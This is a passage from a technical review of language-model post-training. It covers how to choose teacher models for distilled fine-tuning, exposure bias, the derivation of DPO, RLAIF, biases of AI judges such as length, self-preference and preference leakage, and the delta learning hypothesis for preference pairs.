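Developers usually pick the strongest model they can use as the teacher. Xu and colleagues tested this practice with 20 teachers from seven model families and five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Every teacher answered the same 100,000 prompts, and they fine-tuned each base model on each set of answers. They scored each resulting student by averaging its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. GPT models judged the answers on both benchmarks.

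Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen2.5 72B was an exception, as one of the two best teachers overall. Students also tended to do relatively well with teachers from their own family. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model learned most from its instruction-tuned version. This has little practical use, because anyone who has that version doesn't need to train another.

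GPT-4 came last in a separate comparison of seven teachers. Its student scored 5.7, compared with 14.9 for Gemma 2 9B's student and 16.2 for Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's shorter answers put its student at a disadvantage with the judges, but length can't explain the whole gap, because the student also came last on the length-corrected half of the score. Some of the gap may still reflect the judges' stylistic preferences.

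The researchers' explanation is compatibility. They compare a large model's answers to a college textbook, which may be excellent and still be of little use to a primary school pupil. To measure this, they calculate the student's average loss L on a teacher's answers before any training, and use it to discount the average score r that a reward model gives those answers:

CAR = r / (1 + βL)

The constant β, which is 3 in the paper, sets how much compatibility counts. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.7. The first teacher scores 2.5 and the second scores 2.9, so the second is the better choice despite its lower reward.

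The evidence for this formula is weaker than the evidence for the problem it addresses. Its ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the students' results, but the best reward model reached 0.87 without adjusting for compatibility. Another reward model reached only 0.57. On these figures, a developer would gain more from choosing a good reward model than from adjusting for compatibility.

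Later work, mostly in maths, gives better support for matching the teacher to the student. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had nine teachers answer maths questions and kept only the questions that all nine got right, so that wrong answers couldn't explain differences between the students. Students of more accurate teachers still didn't consistently do better.

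Hu and colleagues therefore choose a teacher separately for each question. They collect correct answers from 30 models and estimate how much training on each answer would change the student's parameters. The estimate combines the answer's improbability under the student model with how similar the student's internal representations of the answer's tokens are. For each question, they pick an answer at random from the fifth with the lowest estimates, train the student on the chosen answers, and recalculate the estimates for the next round. Averaged over six benchmarks, the method beat its strongest rival by 3.2 to 3.5 points for students of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

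On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the same method had a clear advantage only for the 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 68.6, against 62.7 with the next best method. The smaller students gained less than a point. A single teacher wrote ten answers to each prompt, so these tests show more about how to choose answers than about how to choose a teacher. The students had been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so a low score may mean that poorly matched answers damaged existing skills.

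Other researchers have tried to reduce the compute needed to choose a single teacher. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) examines the direction and size of the changes that training on a teacher's answers would make to the student, known as gradients. On maths tasks, a score based on these gradients predicted the student's later accuracy better than the teacher's own performance or the student's initial loss did. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares the probability the student assigns to each token with that token's rank among the alternatives. With only 200 sample answers from each of six teachers, this method came close to picking the best one.

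These scores don't transfer reliably between settings. When Hu and colleagues tried both on their own data with the 7-billion-parameter student, the gradient score led to an average result of 56.8 and the ranking score to 46.9. A cautious developer would sample a few hundred answers from each of several candidate teachers, rule out the obviously unsuitable teachers and run a small training trial with the rest. The trial should include refusal if the student is meant to refuse some requests, since these studies chose teachers for maths, reasoning and helpfulness.

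### Errors that compound

Even with a well-chosen teacher, distilled SFT has a structural weakness. During training, the student predicts each token after a prefix (the answer so far) that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own prefix. Once it writes something the teacher wouldn't have written, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality exposure bias. In distillation, they measure it as the student's average error on its own prefixes minus its average error on the teacher's.

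*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) traces the problem to behaviour cloning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's actions. A self-driving car trained only on recordings of good driving has many examples of staying in the middle of the lane, but may have none of getting back to it. In 2011 Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which collects the expert's advice in the situations the learner gets into.

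*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the student's error grows with the square of the answer's length. Let ε be the chance that the student departs from the teacher at any one token. By position l, the chance that it has already departed is at most about lε. If every token after a departure is wrong, summing these chances over an answer of L tokens gives about εL²/2 wrong tokens on average. With ε at 0.001, that is 5 wrong tokens in an answer of 100 tokens and 20 in an answer of 200. A student that recovered immediately after each wrong token would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong tokens, respectively.

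Real answers are rarely so fragile that changing any one token ruins them. Wang and colleagues' Bridge-Garden paper distinguishes "bridges", where the next token has to be exact, from "gardens", where several would do. Writing a minus sign for a plus can ruin a calculation, but replacing "excellent" with "great" hardly ever matters. Wang and colleagues also added the teacher's chosen tokens as targets to a method that matched the teacher's full probabilities. The student then fitted the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text but did better on benchmarks, because its exposure bias fell. A likely reason is that a single target token leaves less probability on wrong tokens at the bridges.

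Ordinary chat probably has many points where several different continuations would be acceptable, so mistakes should do the most damage in long reasoning and in tasks with many actions. But alignment also has points where the choice of words matters a lot, such as the start of a refusal. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning implicitly teaches a model that everything before the current token is correct, which fits the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found.

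One remedy is to have the student start an answer and the teacher continue it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*. Their method, OLIVE, trains the student only on the teacher's part and repeats the process with new beginnings as the student changes. Because OLIVE uses only text, it also works with closed teachers.

The researchers tested OLIVE on difficult synthetic reasoning problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 3.3 percent of them before training, 5.6 percent after ordinary distilled SFT and 7.8 percent after OLIVE. A 4-billion-parameter student solved 18.1, 19.9 and 23.5 percent. When one success in eight attempts was enough, the larger student did slightly better with ordinary SFT, at 53.3 against 52.2 percent, so OLIVE seems to have helped mainly with consistency. With GPT-5.4-mini as a text-only teacher, OLIVE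 beat ordinary SFT by 13 percent on ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks. These tests measure skill, and it is an open question whether the same approach makes refusals or good manners more robust. On-policy distillation goes further and has the student write the entire text.

### How Olmo 3 uses teachers' answers

*Olmo 3* gives an open recipe for two kinds of model: Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. For the Think models, the developers chose teachers by type of prompt. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, answered many of the maths, coding and precise-instruction prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat and safety prompts.

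The team filtered out unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition, mentions of date cutoffs and other developers, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, they also removed answers in which the assistant identified itself as another model. In a separate step, they deleted training examples that overlapped heavily with the test questions.

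To train Instruct, the developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. They started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model, which raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Instruct's answers were still short and contained no leftover reasoning.

Written answers seem to teach some parts of alignment more fully than others. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 81.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and 89.5 on a set of safety tests, where higher is safer. Preference training barely changed either score, but it raised the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 21.8 to 43.3 percent. The supervised stage had therefore supplied most of the model's instruction following and measured safety, but only about half of its chat performance.

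More imitation wouldn't necessarily have closed that gap. When the developers fine-tuned the Think model further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, its performance got worse, and they concluded that the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by copying. The same answers became useful once the developers paired each one with a worse answer from a much smaller model and trained the Think model to prefer the better one.

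## Training on the teacher's rankings of answers

When a teacher ranks answers, the student learns from the teacher's judgements rather than by copying text. Several models answer a prompt, the teacher scores their answers, and the student learns to favour the kind of answer that scored well. Developers call these scores AI feedback because they come from a model instead of human raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, describes this as using the probability that a model prefers one answer to another in place of the probability that a person does. How well this works depends on how closely the model's choices match people's and on how training handles the mismatches.

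### From a prompt to a preference pair

Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's judgements that many later projects have also used. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and collected an answer from each, for a total of about 256,000 answers.

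The pool deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. Llama 2's chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters write in a similar style but differ in quality, so the same style appears in better and worse answers. If only the strongest model had formatted its answers neatly, a student could have learned the formatting without the better content.

GPT-4 read all four answers to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of what each score meant and had to give a reason for every score. There is some evidence that scoring the four aspects separately helped. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four scores and another on a single overall score, adding the same human data to both. On one set of human comparisons, the first model predicted people's choices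 65.2 percent of the time and the second 62.0 percent. On three other sets, they were within about a point of each other. GPT-4 had given the overall scores to one answer at a time, so the first model's advantage may have come from GPT-4 seeing the answers side by side when it scored the four aspects.

Tunstall and colleagues turned these scores into preference pairs. Suppose the four answers to a prompt average 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2. The answer with 4.5 becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected one. They picked at random instead of always taking the worst answer to make the data more varied and the task harder. Researchers have since studied which rejected answers work best. Each pair records only which answer ranked higher, so 4.5 against 4.25 counts as much as 4.5 against 2.

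GPT-4's choices matched people's only moderately well. Cui and colleagues had three students at their university compare 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7 percent of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with each other between 54.7 and 58.1 percent of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 is about as good a rater as another person. But a single judge repeats any fixed preference across the whole dataset, while the quirks of many human raters partly cancel out.

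### From a reward model to DPO

The older way to use preference pairs is to train a reward model r, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a number. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the judge's choices.

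Reinforcement learning then looks for the language model π whose answers maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The second term penalizes the student for drifting away from the reference model, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the student could move towards strange answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

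This problem has an exact solution on paper. The best model takes each answer's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each 50 percent, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The better answer's probability rises to 88 percent when β is 0.5 and to more than 99.99 percent when β is 0.1. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it requires summing over every text the model could write, so nobody can use the formula directly.

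Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the best model:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it disappears in the subtraction. What remains is the probability of the judge's choice, written entirely in terms of two language models. The student can therefore take the place of π* and train on the pairs directly. With y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is

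−log σ( β log( π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) ) − β log( π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x) ) )

For each pair of answers, the software runs both answers through the student and the reference model, which gives four log-probabilities. It then computes the loss from these and updates the student. The student doesn't have to generate any answers during training.

At the start of training, the student and the reference model are identical. Both log-ratios are 0, the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose after some training the log-ratio is +4 for the preferred answer and −2 for the rejected one. The student now assigns the preferred answer about 55 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected one about a seventh. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (4 − (−2)) = 0.6. The probability of the judge's choice is σ(0.6) = 0.646, and the loss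 is −log 0.646 = 0.437.

The size of each update depends on how wrong the student is about a pair. The weight is σ of the negative margin, so it starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.354 in this example. If the student had moved the same distance in the wrong direction, the weight would be 0.646. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −9 also give a margin of 0.6 and a loss of 0.437, even though the student has become less likely to write either answer. DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more probable.

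### What Zephyr gained from worse answers

Tunstall and colleagues, who developed Zephyr in 2023, ran a comparison that still helps explain the method, though the model's scores are now out of date. They trained the base model Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass through the data at each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Distilled SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
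| Distilled SFT, then SFT on the top-ranked answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Distilled SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO alone did badly partly because the student never learned the format of a conversation. When asked a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, it answered and then kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns. Rankings seem a poor way to teach a skill the student barely shows, so nearly every recipe starts with SFT.

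The third row matters most because its extra round of SFT used the same top-ranked answers that DPO used as its preferred ones. The student's score fell when SFT trained it to copy these answers but rose when DPO trained it to favour them over worse answers to the same prompts. SFT raises the probability of every token in an answer, including those that had nothing to do with why GPT-4 ranked it highly. DPO compares two answers, so whatever they share largely cancels out, leaving their differences as the training signal.

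The comparison has some weaknesses. DPO also holds the student close to the reference model, which SFT doesn't, and the researchers' peak learning rate for SFT was 40 times the one for DPO. Some of the damage in the third row may therefore come from moving the student too far. The benefit in the fourth row is clear only on MT-Bench, since the AlpacaEval gain over distilled SFT was 0.4 points with a standard error of more than a point.

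Tunstall and colleagues trained the released model with DPO for three passes through the data, and it scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 6.86, GPT-3.5 Turbo 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99. After one pass, the student already ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, a standard sign of overfitting. This apparent overfitting didn't lower scores on either chat benchmark, and the three-pass version performed best. However, it did hurt performance when the SFT stage before DPO had lasted more than one pass.

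Maths and coding remained weak. In an example the researchers picked to show the model's improvement, a company invests $8,000 in software in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, and the DPO model correctly gave $12,000. Asked about a third year, with the investment halved again, the DPO model correctly found $2,000 for that year but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000. Its working was clearly laid out, which a judge may well reward despite the wrong total.

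Learning from pairs of answers can improve a model's maths. In *Olmo 3*, preference training raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 65.1 to 79.6. The training data included many maths prompts, and a reasoning-capable model wrote the preferred answers.

### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

A developer can also keep the reward model and train it on a teacher's judgements, an approach known as RLAIF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest comparison with human feedback. It used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 as the teacher and the smallest version as the student.

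The teacher saw a text with two candidate answers and had to name the better one as "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues recorded its probabilities for the two tokens, which show how strongly it preferred one answer. A label of 0.6 against 0.4 indicates a close choice. Because the order of the answers affected the result, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the probabilities. An answer that received 0.8 when it came first and 0.5 when it came second would be labeled 0.65. They trained a small reward model to reproduce these labels, a step they describe as itself a form of distillation. They then trained the student by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

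On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the student trained on AI feedback to an SFT baseline 71 percent of the time, and they preferred a student trained on human feedback to the baseline 73 percent of the time. In helpful dialogue, the rates were 63 percent with AI feedback and 64 percent with human feedback. The difference between the two students was not statistically significant on either task. In a separate test of harmlessness, raters judged 88 percent of the AI-feedback student's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-feedback student and 64 percent for the baseline. Both kinds of feedback made answers longer, but both students still beat the baseline after the researchers corrected for length. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

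Because people judged the answers, this is better evidence than Zephyr's scores that training on a model's rankings can make a student more helpful to people. However, the tasks were narrow, and the human-feedback student is a good baseline only if the public datasets it learned from were good.

The teacher did not need to be larger than the student. When a labeller of the student's own size judged the summaries, people still preferred the trained student to the baseline 68 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model and had this small labeller score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred that student to the baseline 74 percent of the time, and to the student trained through a reward model 60 percent of the time. This is probably because a reward model is trained on answers the student wrote early on and becomes less reliable as the student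 changes, whereas the labeller is a general model that needs no such training.

Ni, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined several of these methods in *Xwin-LM*. An earlier version used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but they replaced it because they found it hard to train on larger models. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 models on about 6,000 conversations with GPT-4. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers from the 70-billion-parameter version, and they trained a reward model on about 228,000 of these comparisons. For each of another 96,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers and the reward model ranked them. They trained smaller students on the top-ranked answers with SFT, then on pairs of answers with DPO.

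Xwin-LM's 7-billion-parameter student scored 5.84 on MT-Bench after its first fine-tuning, 6.32 after SFT on the top-ranked answers and 6.63 after DPO. SFT on highly ranked answers had hurt Zephyr. It may have helped Xwin-LM because the answers all came from a larger model with the same training as the student, while Zephyr's came from 17 models with different styles of answering. Good answers can therefore help without being contrasted with worse ones, but DPO produced the best result in both projects.

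To see what preference training had changed, Ni and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter student answer each AlpacaEval question once, and then 64 times with the reward model choosing the best attempt. Over the whole process, the win rate of its single answers rose by 7.4 points, but that of its best attempts rose by only 1.1. The student could already write good answers before training on the rankings, which mostly taught it to do so more reliably. This fits the view that post-training draws on abilities a model already has, at least for chat. The reward model had learned from GPT-4, which also judged the test, so the results measure quality by GPT-4's standards.

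### How newer open recipes collect rankings

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, follows UltraFeedback's general method with newer components. For each prompt, four models from an updated pool write answers, and GPT-4o scores them from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects. The answer with the highest average score becomes the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. Including the student's own answers in some pairs improved results. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 271,000 pairs.

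Its developers tested many of the choices in the pipeline:

- New prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts didn't. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs in this way left the average score about the same.
- The choice of judge made little difference. With five judges from OpenAI and Meta, the students' averages ran from 56.6 to 57.3. Scores on AlpacaEval, where taste counts for more, ran from 18.6 to 21.5.
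- DPO was much cheaper than PPO and scored slightly higher. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, and a DPO run about 4 hours on one.

Standard DPO on UltraFeedback, the combination behind Zephyr, lowered the average score of an early Tulu 3 model from 55.7 to 55.2. A length-normalized version, which divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, raised it to 57.3. The comparison is a little unfair because the developers tried one setting for the standard version and six for the length-normalized one, whose scores went as low as 46.8. Still, a dataset that worked for one student in 2023 didn't automatically help a better-trained one a year later.

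*Olmo 3* moved further from UltraFeedback. Many of its pairs are made without a judge. Qwen3 32B writes the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one, on the assumption that the much larger model's answer will usually be better. The developers had little choice for the reasoning models, because there were too few open models with visible reasoning to form a varied pool. For the Instruct models, they also wanted judged pairs. Their first attempt, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models in the pool, brought no gains and did some damage, but judged pairs from a revised pipeline added to the gains from the large-and-small pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives another reason to keep some variety. Pairs from a single strong model and a single weak one raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score by about 0.6 points, while the mixed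 preference data from OLMo 2 raised it by 3.2.

Olmo 3 uses AI feedback again in its final stage, reinforcement learning. Programs check the answers to maths, coding and precise-instruction prompts. For open-ended chat, Qwen3 32B scores each new answer between 0 and 1, much as in Lee and colleagues' version without a reward model. Lambert describes a broader shift from using AI feedback only for pairwise preferences to also using it for rewards based on written criteria, for tasks that no program can check.

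### What judges favour besides quality

A judge's score depends on the order and length of the answers as well as their quality. Order affects small judges most, and Lee and colleagues' remedy of asking twice, with the order swapped, corrects for it fairly well. Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes more helpful. In Dubois and colleagues' test, more detailed answers tripled a GPT-4 model's win rate, and those answers would have won most of their comparisons in a preference dataset too.

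Standard DPO can add its own length effect. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If the student raises the probability of every token by 1 percent, the log-ratio grows by about 1 for a 100-token answer and about 4 for a 400-token answer, so the student can widen the margin with smaller changes per token on long answers. Dividing the log-ratio by the answer's length, as Tulu 3 does, makes the two increases equal. It doesn't correct labels that are wrong because the judge chose the longer answer only for its length. The Olmo 3 developers found that preference pipelines often make models too wordy, so they also corrected for length in the preference data.

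Judge models also tend to favour their own writing. UltraFeedback was exposed to this bias because GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models in the pool. With four models drawn at random for each prompt, GPT-4 would have scored one of its own answers on about a quarter of prompts. Many of those answers were probably the best of the four anyway, so the scores alone don't show how much GPT-4 favoured its own writing.

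A less obvious bias favours students trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned two base models separately on each teacher's answers, producing six students, then compared the students in pairs, using the teachers as judges.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose one student learned from GPT-4o and another from Gemini, and each wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does. Each student averages 50 percent, and 60 is a fifth more than 50, so the leakage score is 20 percent. If neither judge favored its own student, the score would be zero.

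For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent with Mistral 7B as the base model and 27.9 percent with Qwen2.5 14B. A score of 23.6 percent is roughly the difference between winning 62 and 38 percent of comparisons. For students of Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4 and 21.9 percent, respectively. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because the score only detects bias on which two judges differ. If GPT-4o and Llama prefer the same style, each will favour the other's student as much as its own, so their shared bias won't affect the score.

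In each model family that Li and colleagues tested, the smallest student had the highest leakage score, perhaps because small models learn repeated features such as format more easily than deeper ones. Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no safe threshold. Using a related judge reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. The score was 8.9 percent when the judges were other models from the teachers' own series, and 2.8 percent when they were from older series by the same companies.

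Rankings leaked far less than text. The researchers first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then had each teacher compare two answers to each prompt and trained the student on the verdicts with DPO. The score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 percent. This makes sense because a verdict contains none of the teacher's wording. But in a typical recipe, the student trains on a teacher's text before it trains on the rankings, so it gets both signals.

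When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, they did about as well as chance, so they weren't favouring those answers because they recognised them. A small classifier, however, could tell the three students' answers apart 82 percent of the time. Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Changing the format had nearly as large an effect. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered the score only from 18.8 to about 14.5 percent, so something besides surface style is probably involved too.

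### When one judge both trains and tests the student

When the same model ranks the training answers and grades the test, its biases can look like progress in the student. Suppose GPT-4 ranks answers with bullet points slightly above equally good answers in prose. DPO on those rankings trains the student to use more bullet points, which raises its MT-Bench score when GPT-4 is the grader, even though its answers are no more useful. A bias in the test alone would still favor models that happened to use bullet points, but training would not have pushed the student to use more of them.

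Zephyr and Xwin-LM were both open to this problem, as Zephyr's developers acknowledged. Ni and colleagues faced it too when they found that a student trained on GPT-4's answers had a win rate almost 10 points higher than one trained on a similar amount of text from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They offered two explanations, which they couldn't distinguish with their experiment: that GPT-4's answers were better, and that GPT-4 as a judge favoured models trained on its own text.

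Human ratings can show how large the problem is. Cui and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter student by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained partly on GPT-4's scores. They had both GPT-4 and people judge 266 comparisons between the student and other models. On average, the student won 67.3 percent according to GPT-4 and 64.3 percent according to people, which suggests only a small inflation. The two differed much more on individual prompt sets. On prompts from UltraChat, the student won 61.0 percent according to GPT-4 but 46.3 percent according to people. On a set of complex instructions, it won 57.1 percent according to GPT-4 and 68.1 percent according to people. Each set had fewer than a hundred comparisons, so some of this difference is noise, but close averages don't prove that a judge model and human raters prefer the same answers.

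Evidence from public leaderboards is thinner. Li and colleagues compared rankings on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with those on LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which had learned from ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and the judge itself ranked one place higher. Three models are too few to tell much about how widespread the effect is.

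A simple precaution is to test with a judge from another company. This removes the direct link between the labels and the score, but it doesn't correct biases that both judges share, and a bias toward longer answers is common. Length-corrected scores address only that bias. Checking answers with a program, as IFEval does, avoids the need for a judge, but it works only for requirements a program can verify.

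Attempts to correct the judge itself have had mixed results. Li and colleagues took comparisons that people had already labelled, each with one answer from a student of GPT-4 such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points. Neither changing the prompt to address the bias nor paraphrasing the answers reduced it (18.3 and 18.7 points), and asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6. A calibration method that estimates the bias on separate examples and adjusts the judge's scores made the only large improvement, reducing the difference to 7.3 points.

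Training data can also combine human labels with a much larger number of labels from a model. Lee and colleagues simply mixed the two and found no improvement over human feedback alone. *A Statistical Perspective* cites newer work from 2026 that treats the AI labels as plentiful but biased and corrects them with a small, high-quality set of human labels. This approach has mathematical guarantees of recovering what people prefer.

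## Choosing the preferred and rejected answers

DPO trains a student on the difference between two answers, so what it learns depends on both the preferred answer and the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the deliberately trivial goal of getting a model to write more bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. The researchers then trained copies of it on answers with only two or three headings.

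| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples. DPO amplified the difference in headings between the preferred and rejected answers far beyond anything in the data, until the model turned nearly every word into a heading. In a good pair, the preferred answer therefore has more of the qualities the developer wants and, ideally, differs from the rejected one in no other way.

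UltraFeedback and its successors have a judge rank answers from many models. Other projects save the cost of a judge by assuming that the teacher's answer is better than the student's, or that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's.

### The teacher's answer over the student's

For *PLaD* (2024), researchers at Georgia Tech and Google fine-tuned Llama 2 13B as the teacher and Llama 2 7B as the student on half of a dataset, then had both answer the prompts in the other half. They treated the teacher's answer y₊ as better than the student's y₋ every time and minimised a ranking loss:

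max(0, β − log p(y₊ | x) + log p(y₋ | x))

Here p is the student's probability and β is a margin. Suppose β is 1 and the student gives the teacher's answer a log-probability of −40 and its own answer −38. The loss is 3. It reaches zero once the log-probability of the teacher's answer is higher by 1, after which the pair has no further effect. The student never has to reproduce the teacher's answer exactly, which a small model may be unable to do. *Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the same reason for using teacher-student pairs.

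The teacher's answer often wasn't better. A reward model scored it higher than the rejected answer for 65 percent of Reddit summaries and only 54 percent of dialogue answers. Training on the pairs still raised the student's win rate against human-written summaries from 33.4 to 40.5 percent, compared with 37.9 percent for SFT on the teacher's answers. In dialogue, where the labels were less reliable, the win rate rose only from 25.6 to 27.7 percent. Reordering the pairs by the reward model's scores added little. The researchers warn that the method may stop producing gains once a well-trained student catches up with its teacher.

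### Learning from two weak answers

According to Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis, a pair can improve a student even if neither answer is better than what the student already writes, as long as the preferred answer beats the rejected one in some informative way. To test this, they removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining preferred answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

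They then replaced the preference data in the Tulu 3 recipe with pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. No judge checked the pairs. The 8-billion-parameter student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original data, which had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, the student still averaged 59.3, although the better of its two teachers averaged only 45.8.

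Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier, in which each model is a direction in space and θ* is the direction of a perfect model. Each teacher's direction has a correct part and an error part at right angles to it:

stronger teacher = aθ* + e₁
weaker teacher = bθ* + e₂
difference = (a − b)θ* + (e₁ − e₂)

Because a is larger than b, the difference points partly towards θ*, however weak the teachers are. For teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent of the time, a is about 0.59 and b about 0.31, so the part of the difference that points towards θ* is about 0.28. The remaining errors do most harm when they line up with the student's own, and random errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such teacher pairs would improve a student that is right 80 percent of the time. Real language models learn from much of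 the same text, so their errors are less random than the proof assumes.

The hypothesis also has practical limits. The researchers built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Students improved more as the quality gap widened, but the gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points. Training a student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both answers were probably much better than the student's own, and training made the student less likely to produce either.

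It is also unclear what a student learns from the gap. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of maths solutions from a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy rose from 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0, whichever solution was right. It rose even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right, so better scores after DPO don't prove that the student has learned to favour correct answers.

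### Olmo 3 and the side effects of contrast

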